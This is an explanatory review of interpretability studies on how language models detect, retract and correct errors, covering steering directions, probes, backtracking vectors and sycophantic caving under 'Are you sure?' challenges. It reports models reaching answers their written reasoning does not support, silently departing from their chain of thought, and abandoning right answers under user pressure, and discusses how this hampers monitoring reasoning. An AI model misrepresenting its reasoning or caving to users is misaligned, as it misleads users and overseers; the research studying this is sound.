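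Steering affects retraction partly by changing whether the model stops right after its answer, which leaves it less opportunity to retract. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B ended its sentence or its reply directly after 74% of its answers to questions like the one about politicians. Steering towards disbelief reduced this to 0.2%, and steering towards belief raised it to 99%. With disbelief steering, the model usually adds details such as the person's birthplace, which can reveal the mistake.

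To separate this from any other effect, Yang and Jia added "is" after the answer so that the model had to continue. The table shows the share of wrong answers that Llama then retracted.

| Condition | Politician-type questions | Children of named parents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 26% | 15% |
| "is" added | 57% | 14% |
| "is" added, steered towards disbelief | 97% | 82% |
| "is" added, steered towards belief | 32% | 7% |

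Making the model continue its reply more than doubled retractions on the politician-type questions but made no difference on the others. Steering had a large effect on both, so it must do more than prevent the model from stopping. Some of the effect of "Wait" may likewise come from keeping the reply open, but Tsui's three added words all signal an objection, so they can't be used to measure how much. Adding "is" to the errors in Self-Correction Bench would be an easy way to find out.

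### What attention carries from the answer

Because the steering acts only at the last token of the answer, later tokens have to pick up its effect through attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which sets how much that token contributes, and a value vector, which holds the information contributed. Steering towards disbelief increased the weights on the answer, so one possibility was that models fail to retract because they attend too little to what they have just written.

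Yang and Jia tested this by activation patching, copying either the attention weights or the value vectors from a steered run into an unsteered one, with "is" added in both runs. On the politician-type questions, the unsteered model retracted 57% of its wrong answers. Copying the attention weights of the most affected heads raised this only to 59%. Copying the value vectors at the last token of the answer raised it to 98%, within a percentage point of full steering. On the questions about parents, copying the weights raised retractions from 14% to 16%, copying the value vectors raised them to 56%, and full steering raised them to 82%.

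The effect therefore comes far more from a change in the information later tokens read from the answer than from a change in how much they attend to it. Later tokens already attend to "Hillary Clinton", but the information they read there doesn't mark the answer as wrong. The incomplete recovery on the parent questions shows that the value vectors don't carry the whole effect in every setting.

Fine-tuning seems to work through the same mechanism. Yang and Jia trained Llama to follow right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". It then rejected 85% of its wrong answers on new questions of the politician type. Steering along the original direction still raised that figure to 100% or lowered it to 28%. The original probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. This suggests that training made the model's representation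 of its answers more accurate and left the link from that representation to retraction largely intact.

The direction has some effect in mathematics too. When Yang and Jia steered Llama towards disbelief at the token where it had made a mistake in a school problem, it then reached the right answer in 20% of cases. This is much weaker than the result for factual questions, but steering can only prompt a second attempt, which the model may also get wrong.

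### When the user asks for a revision

In *Intrinsic Self-Correction in LLMs*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how models revise their own toxic text when asked. They had six small models continue the opening of a passage, then asked them four times to revise the result to be clear, respectful and non-toxic. In a second experiment, they asked the models to make the text more toxic instead.

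The team computed a toxicity direction at each layer by subtracting the average activation for toxic text from that for non-toxic text. They also measured the shift from each revision by subtracting the average final activation over the previous response from that over the new one. In five of the six models, the first shift pointed towards the non-toxic side when the team asked for less toxic text and towards the toxic side when they asked for more toxic text. Shifts in later rounds were nearly perpendicular to the toxicity direction. Most of the change in the responses' toxicity also came in the first round. In Qwen2.5 7B, one automatic toxicity score fell by 0.44 in the first round and by 0.03 in the second.

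The evidence doesn't establish the team's conclusion that a request to revise works by steering the model's activations along this direction. The team measured the shift by comparing activations over two finished texts, one less toxic than the other, so it would probably point the same way whatever had caused the revision. When the team steered the models directly, adding the direction in early and middle layers mostly made the text less toxic, while in late layers the effect was weak and sometimes reversed. This shows that the direction can control toxicity, but not that the request acts through it. A better test would be to ablate the direction while the model responds to the request and see whether it can still make its text less toxic.

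### Do the three accounts compete?

The toxicity account is compatible with the other two because it concerns a different task. In that task, the user has already identified the problem and asked for a change, so the model doesn't need to detect an error or decide whether to mention it. The toxicity direction describes the content of the revision. In the arithmetic example, its counterpart would be whatever changes "3" to "2" after the model has decided to correct the sum.

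The explanations based on role and belief can both be true of the same decision. Role could act through belief if a model represents "1 + 1 = 3" as less likely to be right when a user writes it than when the model does, and corrects the user for that reason. Alternatively, the model might represent the sum as equally wrong in both places but need a stronger signal before it contradicts itself. Role and belief would then contribute separately to the decision.

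Researchers could use the existing directions to test whether role affects correction through belief or separately from it. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and both steered at the last token of the error. The layers also overlap in Llama, where Yang and Jia steered at layers 6 to 14. If role acts through belief, moving an error from the model's reply to the user's message should lower the error's value along the belief direction, and holding that value fixed should remove most of the difference in correction. If role acts separately, the difference should remain.

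The accounts would conflict only over the stronger claim that a model fails to correct itself solely because it represents its answer as right. Yang and Jia's evidence for this claim comes from factual questions that models often get wrong, and the claim is less plausible for "1 + 1 = 3". If a probe could detect the error in the activations while the model left it uncorrected, something other than belief would have to be preventing the correction.

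## Does a model register errors that it never corrects aloud?

Steering along the role direction or adding "Wait" can make a model correct its own error, but neither shows whether the model had registered the error beforehand. The weekend project on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, discussed earlier, offers some evidence that a model can register an error without correcting it. Its author found a direction whose value jumps when a wrong number appears in the reasoning. Of the texts the author checked, the one with the highest value contained a clear mistake that the model never corrected.

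### The error-detection direction

The direction is the difference between the mean layer-20 activations for solutions in which the author had changed a number and those for the unchanged originals. Patching only the value along this direction from one solution in a pair into the other reproduced most of the change in the scores of words such as "Wait".

The author then clamped the value at layer 20 while the model wrote. The model began to doubt correct work when the value was held near the average for corrupted solutions, and left mistakes uncorrected when it was held near the average for clean ones. It also left an error uncorrected outside mathematics, a statement that the capital of France is Tokyo.

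Some of these results could arise because the direction directly raises the score of "Wait", since it points partly towards "Wait" and "But" in the matrix that turns final activations into word scores. The author therefore measured the direct effect on the output separately from the effect of later layers responding to the change. The direct effect was noticeable, but the effect through later layers was larger. Patching the direction also had less and less effect at layers after 20, as expected if later layers need to process it.

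The value rises at the wrong number, before the end of the sentence or line, where a correction would normally begin. It then fades as the text continues, so a model that doesn't object soon may be less likely to object at all. Later layers may also determine when an objection is appropriate, since raising the value too far made the model interrupt itself mid-sentence.

In the author's pairs, an error and a tendency to object always occurred together, so the direction could have represented either one. A high value on the uncorrected mistake, which drew no objection, suggests that the direction represents the error, or at least something that comes before the decision to object.

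This work is exploratory. It covers one model and mostly one layer, and it gives examples of what clamping does without measuring how often those effects occur. The author found the uncorrected mistake by looking at texts with high values, and this method can't show how many errors leave the value low or how often the value rises on correct work.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measured how often activations and text disagree. When asked to rate its confidence out of 5, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 4.55 for its wrong solutions and 4.87 for its right ones. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the first reasoning step predicted whether the whole solution would be right with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the text of that step. In 65% of wrong solutions, the model stated a confidence of at least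 4 while the probe estimated the chance of an error at over 50%.

The gap between 0.79 and 0.59 probably overstates how much information is missing from the text, because the text classifier relied on word frequencies and a more capable reader might have found more. The first step also often contains no error yet, so the probe may be detecting that the problem is hard. To check this, the team compared right and wrong solutions to the same problems. In four ordinary chat models, the wrong solutions had higher error scores on average, though the difference was very small in one of them. The team found no such difference in a reasoning model, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions. At least some models therefore register something about the particular solution, but predicting that a solution will fail is much less specific than identifying the wrong line.

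Factual questions allow a cleaner test, because the answer is short and the model can evaluate it separately. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B roughly 7,200 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The model classified 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

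The team trained a probe on the activation at the line break just after the answer, before the request to check it. With an AUROC of 0.96, the probe separated wrong answers that the model later rejected from wrong answers it later endorsed. The best prediction from the model's stated confidence and its word probabilities reached 0.72. The activation therefore seems to contain an evaluation of the answer before anyone asks for one.

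This result is also evidence against the idea that models detect nearly all their errors without reporting them. If the errors that Gemma endorsed had produced the same activations as those it rejected, the probe couldn't have told them apart. The endorsed answers may still carry some trace of the error, but they mostly lack the signal that precedes a rejection.

Detecting an error is also much easier than correcting it. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. Yet only around 28% to 40% of its changed answers were right, and a second attempt at every question raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The activation after the first answer weakly predicted which changes would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.61, while the model's stated confidence and word probabilities did not predict this.

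In mathematics, detecting errors seems to matter even less, because a model that can't solve a problem gains little from being told that its answer is wrong. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports a test equivalent to perfect detection, in which two models were asked to revise only the solutions that the researchers knew were wrong. Accuracy rose from 60% to 61% in one model and from 70% to 71% in the other.

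### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Reasoning models first write out their working, called a chain of thought, then a special marker to end it, and then a final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the answer can be right even when the working is wrong.

GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution to each problem, stopping immediately after an arithmetic mistake. The tested model then continued the solution. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted opening gave 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model continued with 16 − 6 = 10 eggs and an income of $20, and ended its reasoning there. Its final answer gave 3 + 4 = 7, leaving 9 eggs and an income of $18, but did not mention the change.

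Phan's team tested three such models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all of them Llama or Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the models left the error in their reasoning but still reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. On MATH500, a harder set, they recovered silently in this way in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected 43% of the GSM8K errors in its reasoning and recovered silently from another 20%.

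Phan and colleagues call the silent recoveries hidden self-correction, and they looked for a direction behind it. They derived their "critique vector" in four steps:

1. They ran each of 1,000 GSM8K training problems twice. In the normal run, both the reasoning and the answer were right. In the other run, an inserted error made the reasoning wrong, but the final answer was still right.
2. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the final answer.
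3. They subtracted the normal run's average from the other run's average, and took the mean of these differences over all the problems.
4. They tried adding and subtracting the resulting vector at each layer, and kept the layer where the two had the most different effects on accuracy.

Both runs end in the same right answer, so most of what represents that answer should cancel. The remainder includes whatever the model does differently when its answer contradicts its reasoning.

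The team used a method called the logit lens to see what the vector might represent, multiplying it by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores. In Qwen3-4B, the top words included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". In the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, they included "Wait", "but", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually". These words come from later layers than the ones where the team steered, so they are only indirect evidence of what the steering vector represents.

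When errors were inserted, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer in 77% of GSM8K cases without steering, nearly 90% with the critique vector added, and just above 50% with it subtracted. The models also looked for the first wrong step in ready-made solutions. On one benchmark for this task, adding the vector raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points in all four models, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points. In one example, the unsteered model accepted 9 + 20 = 30 when checking, while the steered model identified the sum as 29. Steering with the model's input embedding of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect in either direction, so the critique vector does more than represent that word.

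### Did the model detect the error or solve the problem again?

A model can silently recover from an error without detecting it. It might have memorised the answer during training, or it might solve the problem again when it writes the final answer, without using the faulty reasoning.

Memorisation is the easier of the two explanations to rule out. Phan's team had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new names, settings and numbers, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The three R1 models still recovered silently in 69% to 72% of cases, and Qwen3-4B in 49%, more than on the original problems.

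The tests meant to rule out that the model solves the problem again are much less convincing. One test removed the question and left only the faulty reasoning, and the R1 models still recovered in 41% to 67% of the GSM8K cases. But the reasoning repeats the facts of the problem. In the duck example, it includes the 3 eggs Janet eats and the 4 more she uses, and then subtracts from 16. A model can work out the right answer from that without seeing the question or noticing the mistake. Another test required the final answer to begin with "Based on my thinking above". Recovery fell to between 32% and 63% in the R1 models, which suggests that they had often disregarded their reasoning before.

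A third test favours the simpler explanation. When the team ended the reasoning immediately after the inserted error, all four models recovered in 67% to 81% of cases, at least as often as when they continued reasoning. The models could therefore recover without any reasoning between the error and the final answer. The final answer about the ducks also reads like a new solution, since it starts from the number of eggs and redoes each calculation.

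Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, argue that this kind of bypass occurs. They took correct solutions from three models, changed one step, cut the text there and let the model continue. In 80% to 95% of cases on GSM8K, the models reached the right answer without acknowledging the change. On harder tasks, they followed the error more often. Gemma 2 9B did so in 4% of cases on GSM8K, 22% on a test of general knowledge and 41% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. For changed numbers in multi-step arithmetic, the figure was 65%.

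This pattern fits the idea that models solve the problem again, because re-solving works only if the problem is easy for the model. It doesn't rule out detection, since errors in easy problems are probably also easier to detect. Jia and Mu's division between silent bypass and open correction depends heavily on the instructions given to the model that judged the cases. Rewording them changed the share of silent bypasses from 4% to 89% of the cases in which the tested model hadn't followed the error. The share of cases in which the tested model did follow the error doesn't depend on that wording.

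Mistakes that the models make themselves are a better guide to ordinary use, and here silent recovery almost disappears. Without inserted errors, wrong reasoning followed by a right answer occurred in at most 1.9% of problems. That figure is low partly because the models rarely made mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model reasoned wrongly on 17.5% of GSM8K problems and recovered on 1.9%, so it recovered from

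1.9 / 17.5 = 11%

of its own errors. For the other three models, the same calculation gives 5% to 9%. These rates are still far below those for inserted errors. Solving the problem again would explain the difference, because a model that got a step wrong the first time will often get it wrong the second time. An inserted error, by contrast, is usually in a step that the model can do.

A model's activations can contain information that leads to the right answer even when its written answer is wrong. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patched activations from chains of thought and, for almost every problem, found at least one patch that produced the right answer, even where the original reasoning had failed. When random vectors of the same length replaced the activations in these successful patches, only 20.7% still worked. But the test required only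 one success among many attempts for each problem, and in failed reasoning the successful patches were sparse and irregular. Finding useful information at some points also doesn't show that the activations signal that the written answer is wrong.

The critique vector has a related problem. One group of runs contains faulty reasoning and the other doesn't, so the vector could represent the presence of faulty text. Phan and colleagues trained a probe on the same two groups, and it separated them almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000. They then applied it to runs in which the model had followed the inserted error to a wrong answer. A probe that detected only recovery should have classified almost none of these as recovered, but this one classified 64% to 68% of them that way. Phan and colleagues consider this close to the 50% that a random classifier would give, and point out that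 the probe classified about 99% of real recoveries as recovered. The probe therefore responds to more than faulty text, but faulty text alone is often enough to trigger it.

They also trained a new probe to separate recovered from unrecovered runs, all of which contained an inserted error. It reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K, so the model's activations do differ between the two outcomes. However, the probe read activations averaged over the final answer, when the model has already written either the right calculation or the wrong one, so it could be detecting that difference. A stronger test would read activations at the last token of the reasoning, before the answer begins. If those activations predicted recovery, that would show that something had changed before the model wrote the right calculation.

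Steering on ordinary problems brought small and uneven gains. On GSM8K without inserted errors, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 57.7% to 62.9% but lowered the 14-billion-parameter R1 model's from 71.3% to 70.3%. On the AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, no model's score rose by more than two problems. Phan and colleagues suggest that a vector derived from simple arithmetic mistakes can't help where the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Adding the vector also made some models, Qwen3-4B in particular, more likely to report errors in correct solutions.

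The vector clearly affects how models handle errors that someone else has put into their reasoning. The evidence fits a general tendency to recheck, or to depart from the text, at least as well as it fits a hidden error detector.

### A backtracking vector from a model that doesn't backtrack

Reasoning models also revise their work openly, writing "Wait" or "Hmm" and then rechecking a step or trying another approach. Researchers call this backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* whether this ability comes from reasoning training or builds on something the model had before that training.

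They generated 300 chains of thought with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and GPT-4o marked where the model backtracked. They took the layer 10 activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each of these points, usually at the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the average activation over all the reasoning. This vector reflects the model's state before it has written any sign of doubt. They then ran the same texts through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that DeepSeek had turned into the reasoning model, and computed a second vector in the same way.

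The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding either one to the base model did not. The base model therefore already represents something that precedes backtracking, and reasoning training seems to have connected that representation to a new behaviour. Yang and Jia found roughly the reverse when they trained a model to judge its own answers. The representation improved, but its link to behaviour stayed much the same.

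The vector doesn't simply make the word "Wait" more likely. Using the logit lens, Ward's team found that the base model's vector did not significantly boost "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did boost these words, but were worse at causing backtracking. Signals also appear before the first word of a correction in Llama 3.3 70B. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that latents linked to self-correction are active in this model while the text is still off topic.

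Ward and colleagues say they haven't found the whole mechanism. The reasoning model's activations have a positive value along the direction in many ordinary passages, so the direction is a poor probe for backtracking. The model also sometimes backtracks when the value is low and fails to when it is high. The vector works only at moderate strengths, not small ones, which led them to suggest that the model combines several such signals. Random noise also made "Wait" somewhat more common, though much less so than the vector did. The experiment covers only one pair of models.

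Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, reached the slightly different conclusion that a base model has some ability to backtrack but rarely produces text that leads to it. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no reasoning training, reconsidered its work in only 0.6% of its solutions to MATH500 problems. When the team gave it the first part of a reasoning model's solution, up to the point where that model had written "wait", it reconsidered in 18.6% of cases.

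They also computed a vector from the token before "wait" and used it to steer both kinds of model. On MATH500, strengthening the vector's influence raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, another base model, by 12 percentage points. This need not conflict with Ward's result, because the two teams measured different things and steered in different ways. Ward's team added a fixed vector and counted words such as "wait". Zhu and colleagues used

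new activation = activation + α × (activation · v) × v

which amplifies whatever component the activation already has along v. If the component is zero, nothing changes. Their main results for base models are also about accuracy and length, and a model can write longer and better solutions without backtracking more.

### Backtracking without an error

When a model writes "Wait" in its chain of thought, there is usually no mistake to correct. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) examined more than 9,000 chains of thought from three 32-billion-parameter models and counted every sentence in which the model arrived at an answer. The models did this about eight times per problem on average, and in around 87% of the runs they arrived at the same answer each time.

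The team thought backtracking might depend on the model's confidence. After each proposed answer, they had the model complete the sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They took the difference in mean activations between high-confidence and low-confidence cases as a confidence direction. Pushing a single token towards low confidence raised the probability of a next word like "Wait" by 36 to 42 percentage points, while pushing it towards high confidence lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points.

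For comparison, they subtracted the activations at earlier proposals from those at the last proposal before the model stopped reasoning. This second direction controlled backtracking about as well as the first but hardly changed the model's stated confidence. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.03. Confidence seems to be one influence on the decision to stop, while the second direction seems to reflect the decision more directly. In at least one model, the second direction directly promoted the marker that ends the reasoning.

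Factors other than confidence also affect when a model stops. Sometimes a model gives up and settles on an answer while saying it has spent too long on the problem. In one of the three models, values along the confidence direction didn't correlate with whether the model was about to stop. Cheng and colleagues also leave open how much the models rely on the direction in ordinary runs.

### Is reflection easier to suppress than to induce?

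Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B mathematics problems, each with a flawed solution from another source followed by a single word or symbol. Words such as "Wait" and "Check" invited the model to reconsider, words such as "Answer" prompted it to give a result at once, and neutral symbols such as "#" did neither. The table shows the share of problems that the models then answered correctly, averaged over three words or symbols of each kind.

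| What follows the flawed solution | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to reconsider | 40% | 59% |
| Neutral symbol | 30% | 34% |
| Demand for an answer | 5% | 15% |

The team subtracted the average activations for one kind of word from those for another, and added the difference at one layer, only at the token of the inserted word or symbol. They could also use this method to identify new prompts, such as "Oops", whose activations were very similar to those of the invitations to reflect. With "Oops", Gemma answered 70% of the problems correctly, more than with "Wait". Steering towards reflection helped, though less than writing one of the invitations. Steering away from reflection had a larger effect. Chang and colleagues attribute this to suppression being less work, since a model only has to stop and report what it has, while reflection requires it to go back, find the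 flaw and repair it.

The explanation is plausible, but accuracy is a poor measure of reflection because almost any disturbance can lower it and very few will raise it. Demanding an immediate answer also leaves the model no room to calculate, so some of the difference between the conditions is unrelated to reflection. The study covers only two small models, and neither had written the errors itself.

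Phan and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they computed their critique vector from harder problems. Steering with this vector raised the 32-billion-parameter R1 model's accuracy at finding errors by at most 5 percentage points, but could lower it by 20.

The asymmetry disappears when researchers measure the amount of rechecking. Cheng's team began steering at a proposed answer in the middle of the reasoning and continued from there. Pushing towards confidence removed an average of 4.2 later proposed answers and about 1,300 tokens, while pushing towards doubt added 4.8 proposed answers and about 2,500 tokens. Neither had much effect on accuracy. Making a reasoning model recheck more is therefore at least as easy as making it recheck less, but it is difficult to get useful corrections from the extra checks.

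Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in DeepSeek's small reasoning models. On MATH500, stronger reflection raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.1% to 87.4% but doubled the length of its solutions. Weaker reflection shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions by about a third and lowered its accuracy from 92.7% to 91.2%. Cutting reflection short can lower accuracy more on harder problems. When Cheng's team steered Olmo 3 32B towards confidence from the first token, its accuracy on the AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Most of the loss disappeared when they did not steer the first 5,000 tokens.

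### What a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought can misrepresent the computation behind an answer in two ways. It may omit something that affected the answer. For example, a reader who saw only the reasoning about Janet's ducks would wrongly expect the model to answer $20. It may also include doubts that did not affect the answer, as in the many runs where a model wrote "Wait" several times and never changed its answer.

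The first problem looks worse in these experiments than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. In the normal runs on GSM8K and MATH500, where the model wrote its own reasoning, the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong in at least 97% of cases. The text can still be incomplete, because models can also revise an answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of activations with no text in between. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model's leading answer changed and did not change back. About half of these changes ended at the right answer.

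How much an answer depends on the written reasoning also varies with the task. Jia and Mu point out that this makes it harder to monitor models by reading their reasoning. On easy problems, an error in the text is often a false alarm because the model will still give the right answer. On hard problems, the model is likely to follow the error, so a monitor has to act before the model finishes. Errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to wrong answers more often than errors three quarters of the way through (33.5% of cases compared with 22.5%).

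Their method also lets developers test how much a particular model's text matters on a particular task. Developers can change a step, let the model continue and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the chain of thought is not good evidence of how the model reached its answer, whether the text is alarming or reassuring.

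## Can a model be steered to hold a right answer and still revise a wrong one?

A user who asks "Are you sure?" tells the model nothing new about the question. The model may still abandon a right answer, which is called caving, or correct a wrong one. Ideally it would only correct wrong answers. A direction that stops caving could help the model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, or it could make the model less likely to change any answer. An experiment that counts only abandoned right answers can't show which of these happened.

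Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted how often four open models kept right answers and revised wrong ones: OLMo-2 7B and three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). The questions came from MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which contains science questions. Each model first chose a letter without reasoning. The user then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model wrote a free reply up to a fixed number of tokens. Lee then added "Final answer: (" and recorded which letter the model considered most probable.

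The cave rate is the share of right first answers that became wrong, and the correction rate is the share of wrong first answers that became right. Reading the answer letter directly avoids mistaking politeness for caving. OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its full-length replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right" but gave up only 20% of its right answers.

### Short replies hide corrections

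The table shows the results for the three larger models. The last column is the change in accuracy after the challenge, in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Token limit | First accuracy | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
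| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

Longer replies raised the correction rate much more than the cave rate. With 1,024 tokens, all three Qwen gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, but with 96 tokens only Qwen3-8B's loss is. None of OLMo-2's changes are statistically distinguishable from zero.

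The gains may come from reasoning rather than from the challenge. The models chose their first answers without reasoning, so the second turn was also their first chance to work through the question. Lee didn't test a second turn in which the user asked for reasoning without objecting. Qwen3-4B might have reached the same 71.7% that way, or done better. Some of the caving with long replies may likewise be due to mistakes in reasoning rather than deference to the user.

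### When does a challenge raise accuracy?

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the cave rate and c the correction rate. The challenge repairs a share (1 − a)c of all answers and spoils a share ak, so

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with 1,024 tokens, this gives

0.340 × 0.432 − 0.660 × 0.136 = 0.147 − 0.090 = 0.057

which is the gain of 5.7 points in the table. The change is positive when (1 − a)c is greater than ak, or equivalently when

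a < c / (c + k) = 0.432 / 0.568 = 0.76

With these rates, a challenge raises accuracy if less than about 76% of the model's first answers are correct. With 96 tokens, the break-even accuracy is 0.123 / 0.207 = 59%. The model starts above that, at 65.8%, so the challenge lowers its accuracy.

This break-even rule follows from the definitions, so it always fits the data it comes from. It predicts the effect on new questions only if the two rates stay the same, and they vary a lot. On ARC, the same model gives up right answers less often and corrects wrong ones more often, so its break-even accuracy is 93%.

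Lee also challenged every answer. In ordinary use, *a* would be the accuracy of only the answers that users challenge. If users challenge wrong answers more often than right ones, *a* is lower and challenges are more useful than the benchmark suggests.

### Do caving and correcting share a signal?

A single tendency to change answers could produce both caving and correction. If it did, whatever separates the wrong answers a model keeps from those it corrects should also separate the right answers it keeps from those it abandons. Lee tested this by training linear probes only on questions the model first answered wrongly and scoring the probes on questions it first answered correctly. The probes read activations at the last token before the reply.

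With short replies, the probes predicted caving with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.69 in the three larger models. They also improved on predictions based on the model's confidence in its first answer. With 1,024 tokens, the AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.60, and the probes added nothing to the confidence-based predictions.

The activations can't explain the difference, because Lee recorded them before the reply began, so only the outcomes changed. When a reply stops early, the outcome seems to depend largely on how readily the model changes its answer when the user objects, while with a full reply it depends more on what the model works out. Question difficulty may then affect the two outcomes in opposite ways, since a model is more likely to correct a wrong answer on an easy question and to abandon a right one on a hard question. That would explain why some AUROCs fell below 0.5.

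Caving remains partly predictable even with full replies. In Qwen3-4B, confidence alone predicted it with an AUROC of 0.797, and adding a probe on activations from before the first answer raised this to 0.841. The activations still contain information about caving that the probes trained on corrections don't detect.

Evidence from reasoning models also suggests that much of the outcome is undecided when the reply begins. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026), users suggested wrong answers to science questions. Duszenko looked for sentences in the reasoning that committed the model to the user's answer, by having the model continue 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. In one case, the model favoured the right answer until it mentioned the tsunami that had destroyed the user's family village, then switched to the user's suggestion of tidal waves. Probes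 for such sentences were 73–78% accurate at the sentence and 55–68% accurate at the end of the prompt. An accuracy of 68% is far enough above chance that the prompt probably has some influence in certain models.

Lee had first measured the link between caving and correction by the cosine between their difference-in-means directions, which was 0.785. Lee withdrew this figure as evidence of a shared tendency because the cosines were still between 0.6 and 0.9 after the labels were shuffled. The entries of an activation are strongly correlated, so the differences between many pairs of groups lie along similar lines, even when the groups are arbitrary. The probe test avoids this problem because an uninformative probe has an expected AUROC of 0.5 however the activations are distributed.

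### Steering reduced both

Lee computed a "keep" direction by subtracting the average activation for right answers that the model abandoned from the average for those it kept. Adding it at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B with a coefficient of 8 made the model more likely to keep its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, correction fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change.

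Lee then tried to make the direction more selective by removing the component it shared with the corresponding direction for wrong answers. This produced the same trade-off between caving and correction. In Qwen3-8B, the keep direction had little effect, lowering caving at most from 4.8% to 3.2%. In OLMo-2, it did no better than a random direction.

Even a stubbornness direction could in principle be useful with a gate that predicts whether the first answer is right and applies the keep direction only if it predicts "right". In some versions, Lee also pushed the model towards changing the other answers. The table compares the best gates with an oracle gate, which uses the answer key.

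| Model | Best gain with a predicted gate | Gain with the oracle gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 point | 1.5 points |

The gates predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of at most 0.81, so they still made errors, which can protect a wrong answer or push the model off a right one. These errors are the main obstacle in Qwen3-4B, where the direction could add nearly seven points with the oracle gate. In Qwen3-8B, the obstacle is the direction itself, which adds only 1.5 points even with the oracle gate.

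These experiments provide little evidence about steering a model that has room to reason. To save computation, Lee mostly steered with the reply already filled in up to the answer letter, so the models couldn't reason before answering. This setup is close to the short-reply condition, in which caving and correction share a signal. Lee gave only OLMo-2 a free reply, of 256 tokens, because it never changed its answer without one. All the models were also small and compressed to four bits per weight, and Lee used only one wording of the challenge.

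### A possible exception in the attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used almost the same challenge but let the models answer in their own words. They steered Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B along directions from linear probes. Steering the residual stream had little effect on how often the models caved, but steering selected attention heads lowered the rate from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama.

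The team didn't report correction rates, but their other figures determine them:

second accuracy = first accuracy × (1 − cave rate) + (1 − first accuracy) × correction rate

For Llama without steering, this is 0.372 = 0.518 × 0.483 + 0.482c, so the correction rate c is about 25%. With steering, it is 0.493 = 0.512 × 0.750 + 0.488c, so c is about 22%. Steering halved caving but hardly changed correction. In Gemma, by the same calculation, correction rose from 24% to 39%.

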